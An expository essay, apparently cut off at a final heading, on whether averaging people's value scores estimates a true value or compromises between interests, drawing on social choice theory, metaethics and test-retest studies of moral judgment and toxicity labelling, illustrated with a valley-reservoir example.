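# Averaging value functions: estimating one true value or compromising between interests

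## What it means to average value functions, and two reasons for doing it

Averaging value functions combines several evaluations of the same options into one. Each member of a panel scores how good each option is, the scores for each option are averaged, and the option with the highest mean wins. Some philosophers propose much the same procedure for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, using the theories' scores instead of a panel's. In either form the procedure belongs to social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as the study of collective decision procedures, which take votes, preferences, judgments or levels of welfare from individuals and return one result for the group.

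People average scores for two different reasons. One is *estimation*: they may think that there is a correct answer, that every scorer is trying to state it, and that individual mistakes will tend to cancel. The other is *compromise*: they may think that each scorer has a claim to be heard, and that the mean gives each a fair share of influence over the outcome. Both reasons can support the same calculation, so it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing, but they have different implications for whose scores should count and how much.

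### Value functions, weights and scales

A value function is a rule that gives each option a number for how good it is. (Reinforcement learning has a different concept of the same name.) Write vᵢ(x) for the number that person i gives to option x. The weighted average of n such functions is

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

or Σ wᵢvᵢ(x) for short. The weight wᵢ is the multiplier that fixes how much person i's function counts. Weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, so the average always lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest score that went into it. If all n people have the weight 1/n, V is the ordinary mean.

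The formula only makes sense if the numbers mean the same thing from one person to the next. Suppose two people mark two options out of ten. The first person gives them 8 and 5, the second gives them 3 and 5, and the first option wins by an average of 5.5 to 5.0. If the second person holds the same opinions but marks out of twenty, their scores become 6 and 10, and the second option wins by 7.5 to 7.0. Doubling a person's scores has the same effect on the ranking as doubling their weight relative to everyone else's, so choosing a scale carelessly sets people's weights without justification.

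Averaging value functions requires that a gain of one point for one person be comparable with a gain of one point for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition interpersonal unit comparability, and gives the classical utilitarian sum, which ranks options by total welfare, as a rule that becomes available once the condition holds. Functions that meet it are on a common scale. Their baselines can still differ. If we multiply every function by the same positive number a, then add to each person's scores a constant bᵢ of their own, the average becomes aV(x) + Σ wᵢbᵢ. The added term is the same for every option, so the ranking doesn't change. For example, a marker who gives every option the same few extra points has no effect on the ranking.

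Whether real scores ever meet this condition is a long-standing puzzle. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a 2020 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, starts from the standard economic notion of utility, a number that represents a person's preferences and whose unit is arbitrary. The paper points out that Alice's and Bob's preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob. One old remedy, the zero-one rule, rescales each person's function so that their best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0. But this gives a person who hardly cares the same spread of scores as a person whose livelihood depends on the result. The paper tentatively favours equalising the variance, a measure of how widely a function's scores spread around their mean. This handles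 oddly shaped functions better, but it also stipulates the spread.

The difficulty is less severe when everyone is estimating the same quantity, as when several people guess a weight in kilograms. The question specifies the unit, and the remaining worry is the practical one that people may use the same marking scheme differently.

### The valley example

Five people, P1 to P5, score three plans for a valley on a scale from 0 to 10. Plan A is a reservoir, plan B is a small weir, and plan C is to build nothing. We assume for now that a point is worth the same whoever awards it, and give each person a weight of 1/5.

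| | A: reservoir | B: small weir | C: no building |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| P2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| P3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| P4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| P5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **Mean** | **6.2** | **6.0** | **5.0** |

The reservoir wins narrowly. The totals behind the means are 31, 30 and 25, so A and B would have tied if any one person had given A one point less. Three people put the reservoir first and two put it last. Nobody ranks the weir first or last, and all five give it the same score.

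The scores in the table can be read in two ways. P4's score of 1 for the reservoir might be a *judgment* of how good the plan is, all things and all people considered. P4 may have looked at the costs and the likely rainfall and concluded that the plan is bad for everybody. But the 1 might equally reflect P4's *interest*, meaning what the plan would do for P4, whose house perhaps stands below the proposed waterline. The case for letting A win depends on which reading is right.

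### One sum, two defences

We can first treat the scores as judgments. We then assume that each plan x has a *true value* v*(x), independent of anyone's value function, and that each score is that value plus an error: vᵢ(x) = v*(x) + eᵢ(x). The figure of 6.2 is an estimate of how good the reservoir is. Weights express reliability, so equal weights mean that we have no reason to trust one of the five more than another. If we learned that P2 was a hydrologist and that P3 had misread the plans, we should change the weights.

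The field of epistemic social choice studies this approach. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) describes the field's task as uncovering a hidden ground truth from votes that are noisy reports of it. The paper allows different weights for voters of different expertise, but warns that expertise is hard to estimate when the only information about the voters is how they voted on a single issue. The valley panel is in much the same position. Agreement with the panel has no value in itself on this approach. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) uses the example of judging an ox's weight to argue that where an objective answer exists, the group wants the judgment most likely to be true, and it matters little how many individuals share it.

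The scores can instead represent interests. P4's score of 1 is then a correct report of how badly P4 would fare, and consulting the other four cannot improve it. Averaging becomes a way to decide what to do when people want different things, and 6.2 is the mean of how well the five people would fare with the reservoir. Each person's weight represents their standing, meaning the strength of their claim to be counted, so using equal weights amounts to claiming that all five have the same standing. A child who lives in the valley would have full weight even if they knew nothing about dams, while a hydrologist from another country would have none, however expert.

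Standing is different from having a lot at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey on votes between two alternatives. They define a voter's stake as the difference in utility between the outcome the voter prefers and the other one, and show that total utility is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. The weights are needed because a yes-or-no vote doesn't show how strong a preference is, but scores already include that information. Between the reservoir and no building, P4 stands to lose 8 points and P5 only 4, and the mean reflects that difference even with equal weights. Giving P4 extra weight for having more at stake would count the stake twice.

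Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005) describes the same two views for elections. In one, voters' preferences are idiosyncratic, and the vote serves only to find a compromise candidate who maximises their combined welfare. In the other, some candidates are better in an absolute sense that does not depend on the voters, and voters' preferences are noisy estimates of that quality.

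Their main positive result is that every scoring rule picks the best guess at a hidden truth under some pattern of error. A scoring rule gives a candidate a fixed number of points s(r) for being ranked in place r on a ballot, and the candidate with the most points wins. Suppose that a correct winner w exists, that voters err independently, and that the probability of a ballot placing w in position r is proportional to 2 to the power s(r). Multiplying these probabilities across all the ballots gives a number proportional to 2 to the power of w's total score. The candidate who makes the observed ballots most probable is therefore the one with the most points. This holds even if somebody adopted the rule purely to share out influence fairly, so we can infer little from a scoring rule about the justification for using it.

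This does not support the estimation reading of any particular vote. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that if errors need not be independent, every voting rule gives a best guess under some error pattern, so such a pattern supports the estimation reading only if it describes the voters. The rule alone doesn't show which reading applies, and the same is true of averages of scores. In social choice theory an aggregation rule is a mapping from individual inputs to a collective output, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, different sets of instructions can produce the same mapping. "Estimate the true value, trusting everyone equally" and "give everyone an equal share" both turn the valley table into 6.2, 6.0 and 5.0.

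The same ambiguity arises when the functions belong to moral theories. The most common proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to weight each theory's scores by one's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory, and to choose the option with the highest weighted sum. This resembles estimation, since the weights follow the chance that each theory is correct. But *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives a case where the result seems perverse. Someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has a credence of 0.0001% in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories put the same value on saving a life, the view with almost no credence determines the choice in nearly every case that involves lying. The paper proposes rescaling the theories so that those with equal credence have "equal say",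 which is the language of compromise. It also notes the natural objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. That objection seems right about fairness, so the case for rescaling has to rest on other grounds that the paper mentions, such as the wish to avoid fanatical conclusions or the lack of any true scale for comparing the theories.

### Moral realism, anti-realism and the simple thesis

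Averaging value functions can estimate a true value only if there is one, and whether there is one is a question for metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them succeed. It treats independence from human thought as something that some accounts add. The stronger definition suits the present question better, because it should be possible for all the scorers to be wrong about the value they are estimating. *Moral anti-realism* is the denial of realism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into three positions. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments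 do not aim at truth at all. A. J. Ayer, for example, thought that calling stealing wrong expresses disapproval of it. Error theorists hold that moral judgments aim at truth but always fail, much as an atheist thinks of claims about what God wants. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think that these depend on us, as the price of a diamond does.

The simple thesis about averaging is that realism calls for estimation and anti-realism calls for compromise. The valley example shows why this is appealing. If there is a fact about how good the reservoir is, then P1's 9 and P4's 1 cannot both be right, and it makes sense to ask where the truth probably lies. If there is no such fact, it seems that P1 and P4 merely want different things and only have to settle on a compromise.

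Something close to the thesis appears in work on machine ethics, where researchers have to decide what a large collection of human moral judgments can be used for. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that if moral realism is false, nobody can benchmark the ethics of an AI system, since there is no ground truth to compare its answers with. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) considers the anti-realist reply that people's decisions are the closest available substitute for ground truth, and that a system matching them at least maximises social acceptability. The paper grants this but calls it beside the point, because researchers often believe they are measuring ethical facts when they are measuring sociological ones.

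*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgments, does not choose between the two reasons. The paper suggests that if there are objective moral truths, collecting and refining many people's judgments may converge on them. If morality is a human construct, the same method yields a representative and consistent picture of the moral common sense that many people share. The first aim is estimation, but the second falls short of compromise, because describing what most people think does not ensure that anyone's interests get a fair share.

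That gap is a reason to test the thesis before relying on it. Even if realism is true and there is a correct answer, the five people in the valley may be reporting something else. If anti-realism is true and there is no correct answer, it may still not follow that each of them has a claim to be counted. This matters because the same fifteen scores can make the reservoir, the weir or the untouched valley the winner, depending on what the five people are reporting and what the average is for.

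## Finding out whether people report a judgment or their own interest

Before averaging the scores for the valley, we need to know whether the five people were judging how good a plan is for everyone or reporting their own interest, which is how good the plan is for them.

Suppose that P4 answered the second question and the other four answered the first. The four judgments average 7.5 for the reservoir, 6.0 for the weir and 4.0 for no building. Adding P4's row lowers the reservoir's average to 6.2, which is a worse estimate because P4 was not trying to estimate anything. It isn't a compromise either, because the table leaves out how the reservoir would affect the other four. The average may also count the flooding of P4's house twice, since conscientious judges will already have allowed for it in their own scores.

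### Rousseau, Condorcet and Bentham

Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew the distinction in *The Social Contract* (1762), where he contrasted the general will, which aims at the citizens' common interest, with the will of all, which is only the sum of their private wills. In his view, an assembly asks its members whether a proposal serves the common interest, so a citizen who is outvoted was mistaken about the answer. A citizen who sells his vote answers a different question, whether the proposal benefits a particular man or party.

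This passage matters to a dispute about Rousseau and his contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet. Condorcet's jury theorem is about a group choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer. If the members vote independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows if they are right more than half the time on average, and 0 if they are right less than half the time. The political scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld had used the theorem to explain why Rousseau disliked factions, because people who vote as a bloc reduce the number of independent opinions. In a reply printed in Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, the philosopher David Estlund argued that the main trouble is instead that members of a faction ask what is good for the faction. A vote for option S does not by itself express a judgment, because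 the voter might mean "S is in the common interest" or "S is in our interest". Estlund concluded that when voters address different questions, they are not pooling their wisdom and the theorem does not apply.

If some people vote for their own interest, the majority's choice may not be the one that the evidence favours. In *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994), the economist Peyton Young imagines a hundred people choosing between options *a* and *b*, where each person has a 60% chance of being right. They vote 55 to 45 for *a*. This result is about 58 times as probable if *a* is the better option than if *b* is, because each vote in the margin of ten multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. Now suppose that 20 of the 55 had voted for what suited them. The remaining 80 judgments divide 35 to 45, so the evidence favours *b* by the same factor.

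People can also ask themselves the right question and answer it badly. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in his contribution to the same exchange, quotes Rousseau's remark that the people always will the good but do not always see it. He adds that self-interest is one of the main causes of such errors, since voters may think they are considering the general good while favouring what is good for themselves. P4 might sincerely conclude that the reservoir is bad for the whole valley because the loss of the house is much easier to picture than cheaper water for everyone else. To an observer, this biased judgment looks the same as a report of P4's interest, but the two need different remedies. Clearer instructions may help someone who misunderstood the question, but they will not help someone who understood it and judged with a bias. Better information or discussion is more promising in that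 case.

Scholars disagree about what Rousseau meant by the general will. Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, separates accounts that define it by a voting procedure from accounts that define it by the common good, and argues that the general will needs both. We therefore can't treat Rousseau as a simple advocate of estimation. But whichever account is correct, Hatch discusses a useful passage in which Rousseau describes a person who puts a private advantage above the common interest. Rousseau says this person still wills the public good as strongly as anyone else, apart from the one benefit they want for themselves. Such a person could honestly give a different number in answer to each question.

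The other tradition comes from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen explains that Bentham sought the social interest by adding up individuals' personal interests, in the form of utilities. Utilitarian economists followed Bentham, while the theory of voting followed Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Waldron (1990), in *Rights and Majorities*, names a kind of vote after each tradition. A Benthamite vote registers what would satisfy the voter, and a Rousseauian vote states the voter's opinion about the general good.

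Waldron also separates a voter's reasons for voting from an official's reasons for carrying out the result. A voter might choose a lower speed limit because he thinks lives matter more than fast cars, and also believe that the limit should stay as it is if most people disagree with him. If everyone voted for whatever they thought the majority wanted, voting would collapse. People on the valley panel could make the same mistake. All five gave the weir a 6, and one or two of them may have done so because they thought everybody could accept it. A score given for that reason is a guess at the compromise, rather than a report of the person's judgment of the plan or interest in it.

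Sen made the distinction part of social choice theory in a 1977 article that separated the aggregation of interests from the aggregation of judgments. According to *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy* (Gilardone and Baujard, 2013), he objected to using one general framework for every exercise in social choice, and thought the economist Kenneth Arrow's framework inadequate for interests. Arrow's framework uses only each person's ranking of the options. In the valley, three people rank the reservoir above the weir and two rank the weir higher. If the rankings express judgments, this is at least some evidence about which plan is better. If they express interests, they omit how much each person gains or loses, which is what we most need to know. Moving from the weir to the reservoir, P1 and P2 gain three points each and P3 gains two, while P4 loses five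 and P5 loses two.

People with a stake can still report a judgment rather than their own interest. Gilardone and Baujard cite Sen's idea that judgments depend on position, much as the moon's apparent size relative to the sun depends on whether the observer is on Earth or in space. P4 lives below the proposed waterline and may know things about the soil, the floods or the neighbours that a visitor would miss. A score based on that knowledge is a judgment, even though P4's own house is at risk.

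### Can a voter's opinion be correct?

Reading votes as judgments assumes that they can be right or wrong. In *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), the economist Duncan Black thought that this made sense for juries but not for elections. We can at least imagine a test of whether a judge was right to find someone guilty, but Black could conceive of no such test for an election. He concluded that "the probability that a voter's opinion is correct" has no definite meaning.

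We can answer Black with a model in which the phrase does have a meaning. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, took up Condorcet's premise that voting aims at the best decision for society and that voters sometimes make mistakes. The model assumes a true ranking of the options. Each voter compares every pair of options and puts the better one first with a fixed probability *p*, greater than one half, independently of the other voters. The probability that an opinion is correct is then *p*, and we can calculate which ranking the votes make most likely. Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, credit Young with clarifying Condorcet's approach, which had confused scholars for centuries.

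The model removes the charge of meaninglessness, but it doesn't tell us whether any actual election fits the model. In a later paper, Young asks why we should believe that there is a best choice at all. He answers that the model suits any problem where people share an objective and disagree about the means. For example, voters might all be trying to judge whether hiring more police, lengthening prison sentences or training former prisoners would reduce crime most per dollar. The three policies have a correct ranking by that standard. Black's missing test exists in principle, because the voters agree on what would count as success. If some of them also care about whether long sentences are fair, they no longer share that objective, and the argument applies only if they share a new one.

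Shapley and Grofman offer another reply in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*. They say that even where there may be no correct choice, we can precisely define the choice that an infinitely large population would be expected to make by majority vote. A voter's competence could then be the chance of matching that choice. This definition is clear, but it makes votes evidence of what the majority would choose. If the members of that population would each vote for their own benefit, a "competent" voter is one who predicts where the majority's interest lies, and competence no longer involves judging the common good.

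The subject of a vote doesn't reliably show whether people are reporting a judgment or their own interest. Procaccia and colleagues give political elections as the standard example of subjective opinions, whereas Condorcet developed his theory for political decisions. Conitzer and Sandholm find the estimation view especially sensible for tasks such as selecting documents. They also point out that modelling where preferences came from makes no sense if the preferences are idiosyncratic, but that estimating the truth requires such a model. Anyone who claims that an average estimates a true value therefore has to explain how the scores came about, while anyone who offers it as a compromise has to explain instead why each person has a claim.

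### When the question changes partway through

In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, the philosopher Thomas Mulligan uses two cases to separate the two kinds of decision. In one, friends with different tastes are choosing a restaurant, and they should treat each other fairly. In the other, doctors disagree about which of two treatments will save a patient. They should find the right treatment, and no doctor can legitimately complain if the group ignores their opinion to do so.

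He then considers a city that can spend ten million dollars on either its libraries or a new ballet company. The choice looks like a matter of taste, but an alderman might say that the residents will never settle whether ballet is better than literature, and propose that they find out which project would make the city happier. That question has a correct answer, and a majority vote based on taste may get it wrong. For example, if 60 people would each gain 2 units of happiness from the libraries and 40 would each gain 4 from the ballet, the libraries would win the vote by 60 to 40, even though they would produce 120 units and the ballet 160.

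Mulligan concludes that most political disputes, and possibly all, are searches for a correct answer, because the parties at least implicitly believe that there is one. For him, even a very general shared goal, such as justice, is enough. He is probably right that people argue about abortion or climate policy as if some answers were better than others. But their votes may not reflect those arguments. Someone can believe that there is a just climate policy and still vote for the candidate who will keep their coal mine open. The alderman's proposal also requires the city to vote again, because finding a better question doesn't turn votes about whether residents prefer ballet or books into estimates of total happiness.

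The same change is harder to spot inside a piece of mathematics. Suppose that someone is designing a decision rule on behalf of many people, for a democracy or perhaps for a powerful AI system. The designer begins with fairness: the stakeholders want different things, and the rule should represent them all and leave them about as satisfied as possible. Next the designer assumes that there is one optimal value function, U*, and treats the votes V as data about it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

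p(U* | V) ∝ p(V | U*) p(U*).

Here p(U*) is the probability, before the vote, that a candidate for U* is the right one, and p(V | U*) is the probability of the observed votes if it is. In the simplest version, each vote is U* plus random noise. The designer finds the most probable U* given the votes and acts on it.

Once we assume a single true value U*, we treat P4's score of 1 for the reservoir as an inaccurate reading of U*, and no longer as a fact about P4 that P4 could demand the rule take into account. If the noise is bell-shaped and equally large for everyone, the best estimate is the ordinary mean, so the result may still look fair. But a more realistic model would allow some people to be less reliable than others, and might give P4 less weight because P4's scores are so far from the rest. That is reasonable if P4 has misjudged the plan, but if P4 has correctly reported the loss of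 a house, the model gives the least weight to the people with the most unusual interests.

The designer could defend the step by arguing that U* is the common good, that it does not depend on what the stakeholders want, and that they were trying to report it when they voted. The calculation then makes sense, but fairness to the stakeholders, which was the original reason for counting everyone, plays no part in it. Alternatively, the designer could define U* as the fairest combination of what the stakeholders want. Each vote is then evidence about one voter's value function, but U* depends on all of those functions together, so it is wrong to model each vote as a noisy copy of U*.

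More elaborate versions have the same gap. The designer might suppose that the population contains clusters of people with different values, and estimate which cluster each voter belongs to. This describes the population more accurately, but somebody still has to decide how much influence each cluster should have, and weighting clusters by size is only one option. The designer might also protect rights by giving a very low prior probability to any U* that violates them. This may well produce good decisions, but it expresses a moral claim as if it were a belief about what U* is likely to be.

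A better method would separate estimating people's value functions from combining them. Bayesian methods can estimate each person's own function uᵢ from their votes or scores, which may be careless or inconsistent. The designer can then combine the results as Σ wᵢuᵢ, justifying the weights wᵢ by fairness rather than by inference.

### Mixed motives

In a large group, some people will usually vote according to their own interest and others according to their judgment, and the result can be one that neither group's reasons support. Jonathan Wolff's *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994) is the standard statement of this difficulty.

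Suppose a hundred people vote on a policy. Fifty vote by interest, and 40 of them would benefit from it. The other fifty vote by judgment, and 20 of them think the policy is good for everyone, though none would benefit. Twenty of the interest voters also think it is good for everyone, but this doesn't affect their votes.

| | Would benefit | Think it good for all | Vote for it |
|---|---|---|---|
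| 50 interest voters | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 judgment voters | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **All 100** | **40** | **40** | **60** |

The policy passes by 60 votes to 40. It would have lost by 40 to 60 if everyone had voted by interest, and by the same margin if everyone had voted by judgment. The official who announces the result can't say that the policy benefits most people, or that most people think it is right.

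Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) reports Wolff's own figures, which are more extreme. Option A benefits 40% of voters, but only 20% of all voters, spread evenly through the electorate, believe that it serves the common good. Everyone who would benefit from A votes by interest, and everyone else votes by judgment. A then receives 40% plus a fifth of the remaining 60%, or 52% of the vote.

These examples depend on a connection between people's motives and their interests. Let *b* be the share of voters who benefit, *q* the share who think the policy good for all, and *m* the share who vote by interest. If motives are unrelated to who benefits or who approves, the policy receives a share of *mb* + (1 − *m*)*q*. This lies between *b* and *q*, so if both are below one half, the policy also loses the mixed vote. In the table, however, four fifths of the interest voters benefit and none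 of the judgment voters do. If the 40 who benefit were divided equally between the two groups, the policy would get 20 votes from each and lose. It seems plausible that people with something to gain are more likely to vote by interest, but that is an empirical question, and the size of the problem depends on the answer.

The examples also work only if some of the judgment voters are wrong. Futility Closet quotes Wolff as calling this the key assumption. If the fifty judgment voters in the table never made mistakes, they would all vote the same way. The policy would get 90 votes if it were good for everyone and 40 if it were not, so the assembly would reach the right decision despite the interest voters.

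### Asking one question at a time

The simplest remedy is to ask both questions and keep the answers in separate columns. The valley panel could receive these two instructions:

- *Judgment:* "Score how good each plan would be, taking into account everyone it affects. Count yourself as one of them, and no more than one."
- *Interest:* "Score how well each plan would turn out for you personally. Leave out your concern for other people, who will give their own scores."

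The last sentence prevents some double counting. If P1 gives the reservoir a low score out of sympathy for P4, a compromise based on the scores will count P4's loss twice. It would also help to tell people not to anticipate what the panel will accept, for the reason Waldron gives. An estimate should then use only the judgments, and a compromise should use only the interests.

The two columns also provide a rough check. If P4 gives the reservoir 1 for its effect on P4 and 6 for the valley as a whole, P4 has evidently understood the difference. If everyone's two columns are identical, either the plans affect everyone in the same way or people have answered one question twice. Asking people to explain their scores in a sentence can help show which is true. "The valley gets too little rain to fill it" supports a judgment, and others can examine it. "I would have to move" explains an interest,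 although the other judges should know this fact too.

If there is room for only one question, the organiser should choose the one that matches the purpose of the average and print it on the form. Instructions make the intended meaning public and give people a reason to comply, but the organiser has to find out separately whether they do. David Estlund's dissertation, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), distinguishes the meaning that a theory of democracy gives to a vote from how people actually vote and from how they ought to vote. Timing may matter too, because Grofman and Feld point out that discussion can strengthen either public or private motives, and that people who learn that others are looking after themselves may start to do the same. A cautious organiser could let the panel share information about rainfall and costs first, then collect the scores privately, before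 anyone knows how the others have voted.

When the scores are old and people can't be asked again, the original instructions are the best evidence, though the pattern of the votes may add a little. Grofman and Feld expect judgments of a shared standard to produce larger majorities between options that are further apart in value. If the true order is A, B, C, the majority for A over C should be at least as large as the majorities for A over B and for B over C. People voting by interest need not produce this pattern. In the valley, all three majorities are 3 to 2 and consist of the same three people. The scores barely pass the test, and they would look the same if P1, P2 and P3 were scoring by their own interest as owners of land that the reservoir would irrigate.

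## Measuring how much of the disagreement is noise

An organiser who can go back to the panel can learn more by asking the same question twice. P4 gave the reservoir a 1. If P4 gives it a 1 again next week without looking up the earlier answer, the score is probably settled. If P4 gives it a 6, at least one of the scores reflects a passing mood, a slip or a hasty reading of the plans. This kind of error is called *noise*. It varies from one report to the next and tends to cancel in an average, and we can measure it by repeating questions.

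### Splitting the variance

Write the score that person i gives on occasion t as

yᵢₜ = sᵢ + eᵢₜ.

Here sᵢ is the person's settled score, the average of the answers they would give over many occasions, and eᵢₜ is how far their answer on this occasion departs from it. If the departures are uncorrelated with the settled scores, the variances add: Var(y) = Var(s) + Var(e).

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 within persons and 3 between them. The variances are then 1 and 9, so 9/10 of the total variance is stable and 1/10 is noise. If the spread is the same both times and the noise in the two answers is independent, we should expect a correlation of 9/10 between people's first and second answers, which psychologists call the test–retest correlation.

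To estimate the noise, we take the difference between each person's two answers, square it, average over the panel and halve the result, because both answers contain noise. Suppose the five people score the reservoir 9, 9, 8, 1 and 4, and a week later 8, 10, 7, 3 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 1, 1, 4 and 0, which average 1.4, so the variance within persons is 0.7. A similar calculation from each person's average puts the variance of the settled scores at about 9.7, so about 93% of the variance is stable. A precise figure would need far more than five people, but the method would be the same.

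Even a small share of noise can decide a close result. The reservoir's mean is only 0.2 above the weir's. If every score has a standard deviation of 1 within persons, the gap between two five-person means has a standard deviation of √(2/5), or about 0.63. The weir would have the higher mean in nearly four repeats out of ten, even if the settled scores favoured the reservoir by 0.2. The organiser can reduce this risk by asking each person several times, since averaging k answers divides the variance within persons by k.

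Repeated asking, however, cannot explain the stable part of the disagreement. P4 may score the reservoir at 1 every week because it would flood P4's house, or because P4 misread the map in January and has wrongly believed ever since that it would. We could write the settled score as a common value plus a real difference of interest plus a lasting mistake, but the data would give us only the sum. A mistake that all five people share doesn't show up in the variance at all. The stable share therefore measures how much disagreement would remain if we kept asking, but not how much of it ought to remain.

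### Test–retest studies of moral judgment

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, most of them British, to judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone can save five people by causing the death of one, and participants marked on a seven-point scale whether that person should do it. The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the repetition harder to notice.

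The average correlation between the two rounds was 0.66. On the simple model above, about two thirds of the variance was stable and one third was noise. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, by nearly two points on average, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Dilemmas don't seem unusual in this respect. Published correlations for other tests of moral judgment ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) had found that answers to dilemmas and to two moral questionnaires were similarly stable.

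A changed answer is not noise if the person had a good reason to change it. Someone who thinks about a dilemma all week may end up with a better view, and averaging the two answers would lose some of the improvement. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore ran a third round, with 241 people in the final sample. They expected changes made for reasons to last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking only weakly predicted who would change.

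This evidence is indirect, because people don't always know why they changed their mind, and someone thinking hard about a dilemma may go back and forth. Still, most of the changes were probably noise.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions more often. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and decided which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The larger of the two studies included 52 people in the analysis. Every session included the same six pairs twice, in varying order. Three of these pairs had an obvious answer and three divided the participants. The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice, so the lowest possible figure is 50%.

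Stability was at least 99% for the obvious pairs and 86% to 88% for the disputed ones. In the most evenly disputed pair, participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, so two people picked at random would disagree about half the time. A person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). This suggests that something like half of the disagreement over that pair was noise. The estimate is rough because it treats everyone as equally stable, while individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%.

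People changed their answers most often when the choice between two patients was close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as waiting time and years of life gained. On the disputed pairs, answers were more stable when the gap between the two patients' weighted totals was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

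Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, but more than half of this apparent self-disagreement came from fitting models to small samples. When the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, but these models were fitted to all of a person's sessions and so had much more data behind them. That figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 79.6%, and the small gap between the two doesn't show that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers.

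The participants had nothing at stake in these choices, so their lasting disagreements were presumably differences of judgment about who should get the kidney. Further sessions would not show which side, if either, was mistaken.

### Slips and settled opinions

Researchers who build software to detect abusive comments face the same problem on a larger scale. They usually pay several raters to label each comment and treat the majority's label as the truth. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing the software's labels with each rater's settled opinion instead, meaning the label the rater would choose most often if they labelled the same comment many times with no memory of earlier answers.

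Suppose that a rater departs from their settled label with probability p. Two labels from the same rater differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-disagreement is r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Few datasets have enough repeated labels to calculate this for every rater and comment. The researchers therefore pool the repeats from comments that divided the raters to a similar degree, then correct the observed split for the expected slips. With two possible labels and a slip rate of p, if a share q of raters chose one label, the estimated share who hold it as a settled opinion is (q − p)/(1 − 2p). With a slip rate of 10%, a 90–10 split becomes unanimous, while a 60–40 split only becomes 62.5–37.5, so slips at that rate can account for a small minority but not a large one.

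The researchers applied the method to 1.8 million online comments, with about 100,000 repeated labels, and found an average slip rate of 12%. They then tested an ideal classifier that always gives the majority's label. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ideal classifier scores 1 against the majority labels by definition. It scored 0.697 against the raw individual labels, and removing the estimated slips raised this only to 0.734. By this measure, most of the disagreement about what counts as toxic therefore reflected people's settled views rather than slips. In contrast, when the task was to identify which sense of a word a sentence used, the ideal classifier matched 99.7% of settled labels.

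The correction is incomplete. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 2,662 cases in which one rater had labelled the same comment at least three times. It brought the ideal classifier's accuracy about 27% closer to the figure they got by using each rater's most frequent label.

When a dataset has no repeated labels, the researchers predict each rater's labels from those of similar raters and treat labels that don't match the predictions as slips. This assumes that each settled opinion is held by a group of raters, and the researchers acknowledge that the method handles outliers badly. Someone like P4, with a firm opinion that few others share, could easily look like a careless rater.

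### Testing the differences that last

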